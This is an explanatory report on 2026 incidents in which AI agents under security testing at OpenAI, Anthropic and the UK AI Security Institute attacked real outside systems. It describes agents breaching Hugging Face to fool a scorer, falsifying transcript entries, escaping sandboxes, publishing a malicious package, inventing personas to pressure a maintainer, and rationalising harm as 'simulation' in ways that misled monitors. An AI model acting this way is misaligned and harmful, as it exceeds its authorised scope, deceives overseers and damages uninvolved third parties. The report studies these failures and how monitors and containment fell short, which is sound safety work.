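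Much of the left-hand column traces back to OpenAI's decisions as a developer. It had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent, and had accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to re-create a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the set-up to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI also thinks the improvised message boards grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents learned that cooperating was beneficial.

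OpenAI nonetheless called the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own timeline makes that hard to accept. Impossible tasks, persistent agents and an improvised message board had already occurred together in May, and agents were breaking into the package store by June. Agents had not attacked another company's production systems before, but the behaviour that led to the attack had begun about two months earlier.

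### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The technical report attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another, which describes the experiments as preliminary. OpenAI did not identify the model it tested. It had stopped running the one that drove the attack on 25 July.

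A drop of that size is good evidence for an operator explanation, because OpenAI chose the bare set-up when a much safer one was available. But it also counts against the model. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and if it is a hundred times more likely to attack outside systems without that reminder, its restraint comes mostly from the reminder. Even the lower rate could produce some attacks over many thousands of runs.

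OpenAI also concluded that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length in their reasoning. But before reaching this conclusion, OpenAI had used hindsight to adjust its review methods to catch this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would have worked.

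An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the staff had an alarm and a roughly correct explanation of it, but they let the test continue. A rule that OpenAI introduced alongside the new monitors may therefore matter more than the monitors. Responders to a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the outside investigators found

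OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the records of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files from the July board.

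OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found and used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the internal research model, and the rest ran a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, without its usual filters. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

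Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. In July, OpenAI had described the agents as stealing test answers. According to the investigators, agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, but held back because they had read the benchmark's published description and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

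The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As with any chain of thought, the stated motive may not be the real one, but there is less doubt that the agents had the relevant information, since it was in their instructions and they repeated it.

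A few agents held back. One judged that another agent was acting maliciously and decided to stay out of it. Another worried about the ethics of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines and did neither, but continued to use its stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher from an account it had come across, and complied when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. That agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. No agent in the records tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

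These refusals show that the set-up did not force every agent to attack, but the investigators found that ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

### The terms of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they said their data was incomplete. It limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board's origins in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later.

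OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked a redaction. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. To get through the records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

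They also wrote that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, although they stood by their conclusions.

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal wrote that he was "troubled by reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of these failures" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a company that controls the dates, questions and redactions has a great deal of influence over what an investigation can find, even if it uses those powers lightly. Uber had no comparable control over the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash.

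The choice of questions matters most for deciding between the two explanations. Six of the seven concerned the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI had investigated. The independent evidence is therefore almost entirely about the models, and the public depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about OpenAI's own mistakes.

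Wijk and colleagues found that ExploitGym had contributed to the intrusion, since impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The share of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved was lower, at 22 per cent, perhaps because models sometimes reached a correct answer by an unintended route.

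The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and it produced findings that OpenAI's account lacked or contradicted. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no attempt by agents to falsify their records that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them apparently small trials. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs, but neither report establishes whether they do. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

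### The case for a plain security failure

Security specialists tended to find the human errors more striking than the agents. After OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August, ESET's security blog, WeLiveSecurity, argued that the incident should not be attributed simply to a rogue agent. "This was a human failing to control the AI agents involved," it concluded. The presentation had also shown that the attack was not too fast for anyone to stop. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the intrusion comprised about 17,600 recovered actions and lasted about four and a half days.

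The agents were not stealthy either. They issued pointless commands, filled logs with thousands of lines of nonsense and left encryption keys behind, according to a post-mortem summarised in iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. OpenAI still took a week to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also found significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

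The most damaging decision was the restart on 7 July. OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had just taken over the package store, yet it repaired the store and gave them access again. It could not have patched the flaw that agents used the next day, because nobody knew about it, but it could have cut the agents off from the store entirely, as it did after 20 July. A reasonably careful company would probably have kept the test off until it understood what the agents had been doing, so the restart looks closer to negligence than to an ordinary mistake.

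Other companies' weaknesses also helped the agents. The first 14 credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded data let outsiders run commands on its servers. Agents went from a foothold on one server to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, which suggests Hugging Face's internal barriers were weak. The agents also launched part of the attack from a system that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way", its chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

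These weaknesses affected how far the agents got, but they do little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test of OpenAI's models, and any company of its size will have some undiscovered flaws. Hugging Face also detected and removed the agents before OpenAI knew about the attack.

### Why better security is only part of the answer

Weak security gave the agents an opportunity, but most software with a route to the internet does not use it to attack anyone. Weak security alone does not explain why hundreds of agents used that route after recognising that they should not.

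The events after the July outage are hard to explain without the model's dispositions. Agents created two new message boards within about a day of the restart, even though OpenAI had erased the original board and closed the known routes. The agent that founded the larger new board did not know about the other. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the original board was running, so the model had probably learned the habit then and kept it after the board was gone.

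The problem also extended beyond one unusual prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced part of the attack and copied private data. On 19 July, agents running a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, used material from the earlier break-ins to regain administrator access to the package store. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reported that at least one safety researcher saw signs of deeper problems with the technology, at OpenAI and perhaps elsewhere.

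Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Platformer had complained in July, in *A big week for AI denialism*, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

Their concern is that containment gets harder as models improve. A sandbox has to work every time, and these agents found several flaws that the software's makers had missed. OpenAI accepted the point when it advised other organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust. A company that treats the incident as a configuration problem will fix the configuration and then run a more capable model in the same sandbox, much as OpenAI did on 7 July.

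Security critics reasonably reply that anyone can pause a test, while there is no known way yet to reliably train such behaviour out of models. That is a strong reason to improve containment first. It does not make the incident purely a security failure, because the models' inclinations were the only reason containment was needed.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not disclose

In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been writing to other organisations' websites. They reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

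OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reported that OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki episode because it classed the episode as misalignment of a kind it had already described.

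This division is based on the damage rather than the cause. In both cases agents used somebody else's service in ways that OpenAI had not authorised, and the Hugging Face intrusion was also misalignment by OpenAI's own August account. If a company discloses only the episodes that end in a security breach, outsiders will learn of the model's behaviour only after it has done serious harm. The owners of a neglected wiki had some claim to know who was filling it with posts, however OpenAI classified the episode.

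OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. The monitors that OpenAI expects to catch the next incident work largely by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's own tests had found that the chain of thought of Astra, which it was releasing at the time, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

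## Why did Anthropic change its explanation of its own incidents?

Anthropic revised its first explanation mainly because that explanation had relied on what the models wrote while they worked, the same kind of text that OpenAI's monitors depend on. In July 2026 the company largely accepted its models' statements that they were in a simulation. Over the next six weeks it tested those statements and concluded that some of the models, especially Mythos 5, had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

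The revision added an explanation based on the model's behaviour and kept the earlier one based on operator error. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed from the internet as intended.

### One faulty set-up, four models

Irregular built all the tests. In each capture-the-flag exercise, Anthropic's prompt described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, although it did. The prompt also left out the list of permitted targets that a human security tester would normally get. In each run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

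Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions against its practice target before it found the real company with a matching name. In September, Anthropic disclosed that the model had gone further in the most aggressive of the four runs than Anthropic first reported. The model had downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of its session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new software. One of the systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real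 internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

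The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026, but Anthropic found it last. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. The model tried seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

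### The case for an operational failure

On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through a test.

The argument was reasonable, because practice environments often contain realistic details, and a model that has been told it is offline has some reason to treat a realistic website as part of the exercise. None of Anthropic's models had pursued a goal of its own, and none had broken out of its environment, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic was also encouraged that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

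The same document already contained some of the evidence against this reading. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that a system was real, and that a human participant going to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. Anthropic criticised that behaviour but still explained the models' actions mainly by their false beliefs.

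Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and identified the three incidents the next day. This speed helped the victims, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion into its systems. But it also meant that Anthropic published its explanation before testing it.

By 31 August, Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were "operational issues alone". It named two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It was still cautious, writing that the models "may have" interpreted evidence in a way that preserved their belief that they were in a simulation.

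It also suggested that flawed training tasks had contributed by rewarding cheating. That spring, Anthropic had stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. To test what such tasks can do, it deliberately trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows only that flawed tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic presented their role in these incidents as a hypothesis.

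### Biased reasoning and recklessness

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. Anthropic conceded there that in July it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because its only evidence was what the models themselves had said. It now explained the models' behaviour by two dispositions:

- **Biased reasoning** is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help to justify what the model is doing.
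- **Recklessness** is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

A model can be reckless without being confused about where it is. Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company. When Anthropic paused the record of the run and questioned the model, 89 per cent of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time it answered that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack anything with the right name that it could reach, and it almost never questioned this.

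The main problem with Mythos 5 was how it treated evidence that it was on the real internet. In the model's written reasoning, Anthropic found only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions, where it clearly labelled new information as a sign of this. In 72 per cent it described the information as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether it was real. When Anthropic showed the same pieces of information, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system.

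That gap is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each item looked real, while nobody had asked the original model, which was working on a task. The copies also saw each item without the earlier context, which included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet. A careful reader who trusted that statement would also have interpreted ambiguous evidence differently from someone who hadn't seen it. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but part of the difference may come from Anthropic's prompt.

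Other answers are harder to attribute to the prompt. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure was close to zero by the time it published, even though it then had more evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the people running the test would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the statement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

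### What the replays added

The most informative evidence came from *replay experiments*, in which Anthropic reran a model from a point in the incident record with something changed, to see whether the model acted differently.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the internet was real | It said that the target might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from 11, but went outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45 per cent) |
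| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued with its original route for publishing the package, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It approached the company's system in 67 per cent of replays, against 69 before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | The figure fell to 23 per cent, and the model mostly just read pages or data |
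| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | It left the company alone every time |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to give up without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Instead, its behaviour hardly changed, although what it said did. In one reply, it began by noting that the package library looked real and ended with "proceeding regardless".

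However, Mythos 5 did respond to an unambiguous statement, so it did not disregard reality altogether. It also responded to a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. For an operator, putting the scope in the prompt takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it may not be enough over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

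The replays also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might still have stopped eventually, since a small chance at each step adds up over a long run. But if whatever made it continue at one step also made it continue at the next, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Either way, the single run in which it stopped was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

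Replays also have weaknesses. The model starts with a record full of its earlier misconduct, and another AI model has to invent the responses of the systems the first model contacts. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the results and could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between versions of the same replay, which the table shows.

### Looking inside the models

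Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with two tools that try to translate it into words. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these, one tool translated an internal signal as "this is real". The other tool found words of uncertainty, such as "probably", slightly more often when the model was calling the environment simulated than in comparable text.

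Anthropic calls this evidence weak, which seems right. The translation tool can produce false descriptions. It sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only summarise the argument the model was openly writing. The results are consistent with Mythos 5 having unstated doubts, but they would not establish this without the replays. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

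Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record past an AI monitor that it uses to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, much the same mistake Anthropic had made in July. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

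### The diagnosis differs from one incident to the next

The explanation based on the model's own behaviour is strongest for Mythos 5. It had reached the real internet within about 30 actions and settled on its plan within about 70, so a long struggle with a broken test cannot explain its choice. It also had to get past several obstacles designed to keep abusers out, so it needed much more than an open connection.

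The incidents involving the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 are closer to the operator explanation. Both models had lost the target they were supposed to attack, and the people who built the test had not provided a working way to give up if it became impossible. The early Opus 4.6 asked to stop eight times. Both models were still wrong to attack strangers' systems, but a working way to give up would probably have prevented both intrusions.

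Opus 4.7 falls in between. It treated the lack of a prohibition as permission. A single line from the operator forbidding access would apparently have been enough to stop it, so leaving that line out was a serious omission. But a company that has nothing to do with a test should not have to tell the test's participants to stay out.

### How often newer models do the same thing

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident so that it could study more than a handful of runs. In the simulation, the model could only solve the task by going outside its stated scope. In 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs.

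These figures come from a simulation run by an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not estimate how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in practice. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic worries that the newer models may be reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, but they may just have noticed that an AI had written the supposedly human messages.

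The results also do not show steady improvement from older models to newer ones. Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22 per cent of the simulated runs, a lower rate than either of the newer models, yet it had attacked a real company four times. A low score in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely elsewhere.

A separate set of ordinary programming tasks tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox when they could not otherwise finish. Mythos 5 tried in about 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the model most likely to try, although its chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70 per cent. Mythos 5.1 did improve on this test, but the results show that models may try to escape even when they have not been told to hack something.

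### A decision made in training

In its September account, Anthropic also admitted that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some early tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

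The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later comparison, a version trained with more tasks of this kind scored a median of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

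Training may also have taught the models to expect simulations. Anthropic trains them in many simulated environments, so they are often right to guess that they are in one. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, mostly tasks using imitation websites or applications, Mythos 5 used that guess to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. Such episodes became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded this behaviour.

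The model explanation therefore traces the incidents to a decision by people at Anthropic, who chose between two versions of the model partly on how pleasant they were to use. Anthropic says they could not have known how much the choice would matter. That makes the choice look more like an ordinary mistake than negligence, but the company had some warning because it had reported milder forms of both dispositions in earlier models.

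### "Not a contributing factor"

In its August account, Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the incidents it had reported in July. It reasoned that the incidents had occurred in another company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

This is true if "internal security posture" means the defences around Anthropic's own network. No model breached them, which matters to customers who store data with Anthropic. But the statement is misleading about who could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic chose Irregular, wrote the prompt stating that there was no internet, supplied models without their usual safeguards and relied on a connection it had not adequately checked.

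Most of the evidence comes from the same document. Anthropic wrote there that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it conceded that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally checked only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. The incidents lasted many hours, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene. The monitors Anthropic has since built reliably catch this behaviour when it runs them on the old records.

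In its new rules, Anthropic also asks its testing partners to take precautions that it could have required before the incidents but did not. Partners should verify before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is in scope and monitor the run as it happens. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

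The fourth incident weakens the statement further, although the statement covers only the incidents reported in July and so doesn't include it. When the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, the command it used failed. That command was part of Anthropic's own software, so a fault inside the company contributed to the intrusion.

### Irregular's version

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. It attributed the matching company name to "human oversight", meaning a lapse, and most of the other problems to internet access controls. Irregular said its engineers normally check that a fictional name does not belong to anyone, but that this web address was not widely known. It also said it usually completes such evaluations in 48 to 72 hours.

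Irregular wrote that the incident did not reveal "anything particularly notable" about the capabilities or behaviour of any of the models. Its reason was that the company's website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This explains why a model was able to attack the company, but not why it would do so after recognising that the company was real, the question that led Anthropic to change its mind.

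Irregular also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic had said each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular described a scenario that matches the Opus 4.7 incident and did not discuss the malicious package. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that Irregular had given three different causes for the matching name: a failure to check, an address too obscure to find and the possibility that someone registers an address after the test is built. Of these, only the failure to check is clearly an operator's mistake.

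Irregular was slow to say how many companies were involved. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that on 7 August it declined to tell a reporter whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A week later it wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular then described the breaches by all four developers' models as the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July.

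Constantin took this to support an operator explanation. If four developers' models all misbehaved in one supplier's faulty environment, the common factor is the supplier, and a model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because models from four developers can also share a disposition. By Irregular's count, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so an open internet connection was far from sufficient to cause them. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model attacked outsiders after failing to reach or solve its intended target, so persistence seems to have been part of the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also went beyond its permitted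 scope in nine of 43 runs in the UK institute's test, where the internet connection was deliberate.

Irregular has since become somewhat more direct about its own part. On 3 November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Time pressure can explain a missed check without excusing it, particularly at a firm whose business is running dangerous tests safely. A promised white paper on safer testing still had no publication date. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were continuing to work with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

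### The investigation by METR

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR, the evaluation group that supplied two of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, would investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. These terms were considerably better than those at OpenAI, where the investigation lasted six days and had fixed dates and questions.

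By then, the arrangement had already led Anthropic to the fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts with internet access that its July search had missed. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026, about a month after the first eight weeks would have ended. Its other recent publications on Anthropic deal with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. In November, METR (2026) summarised tests of how well a newer model,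 Mythos 5.2, can do AI research.

The access Anthropic has given METR has raised questions about METR's independence. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as employees do. Investigators need that kind of access to check a company's account of its training and security, but it can make them dependent on the company's goodwill. For now, almost all the evidence for Anthropic's revised explanation comes from Anthropic. The main exception is the Mythos 5 transcript, which the company published so others could examine it.

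## How can an investigator tell a model's failure from a human one?

An investigator can rerun the model many times, changing one condition at a time, and check whether it still does harm. This works better for models than for people, because an investigator can't rerun a manager's decision. These tests can show how much a particular change would have helped, but they rarely identify a single cause.

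The clearest case is the incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in its own testing in July 2026. AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, so an accidental gap in the sandbox can't explain what happened. Both AISI, as the operator, and Anthropic, as the developer of the model that misbehaved most, then examined the records.

### A connection left open on purpose

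AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two practice networks for capture-the-flag exercises. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

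In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs. But AISI conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

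These counts allow a rough comparison of models. Mythos 5 targeted outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3 per cent. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The open connection alone cannot explain the difference, because AISI gave it to all seven models.

The nine runs were not fully independent, however. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Some of the later misconduct may therefore have started with an earlier run, in which case 21 per cent overestimates how often Mythos 5 misbehaves when it starts afresh.

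### The human causes AISI admitted

AISI accepted that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. It had switched off the developers' filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI had for their own tests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs live.

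AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. This is its hardest decision to defend, because the misconduct began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In AISI's favour, open access was common practice among evaluators, OpenAI had described an escape through an unknown flaw, and four days is a short time for a public body to change its procedures. A careful evaluator could have made the same choice in June, but by late July AISI had good reason to pause the runs or have a person monitor them.

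In some runs, the instructions also contained a simpler error: they put off limits the network that the agent had to go through to solve the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. The network was part of the exercise, so the attempts harmed no outsiders, but these runs became an accidental test of whether Mythos 5 respects a stated limit when it has no other way to succeed.

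AISI thinks impossible instructions contributed to the incident, but it found that some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Impossible tasks also preceded OpenAI's intrusion and some of Anthropic's. Such tasks may make this behaviour more likely, but they are not necessary for it.

The faulty instructions could still have been decisive in the worst run. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), that run had the faulty instructions, and Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. Anthropic judged that succeeding by those methods would have been very difficult, if not impossible. Correct instructions might have prevented the attack on the maintainer without preventing the others.

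### Telling the model that its target was real

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that in August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, better information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic each tested this with replay experiments and published their results on 23 October.

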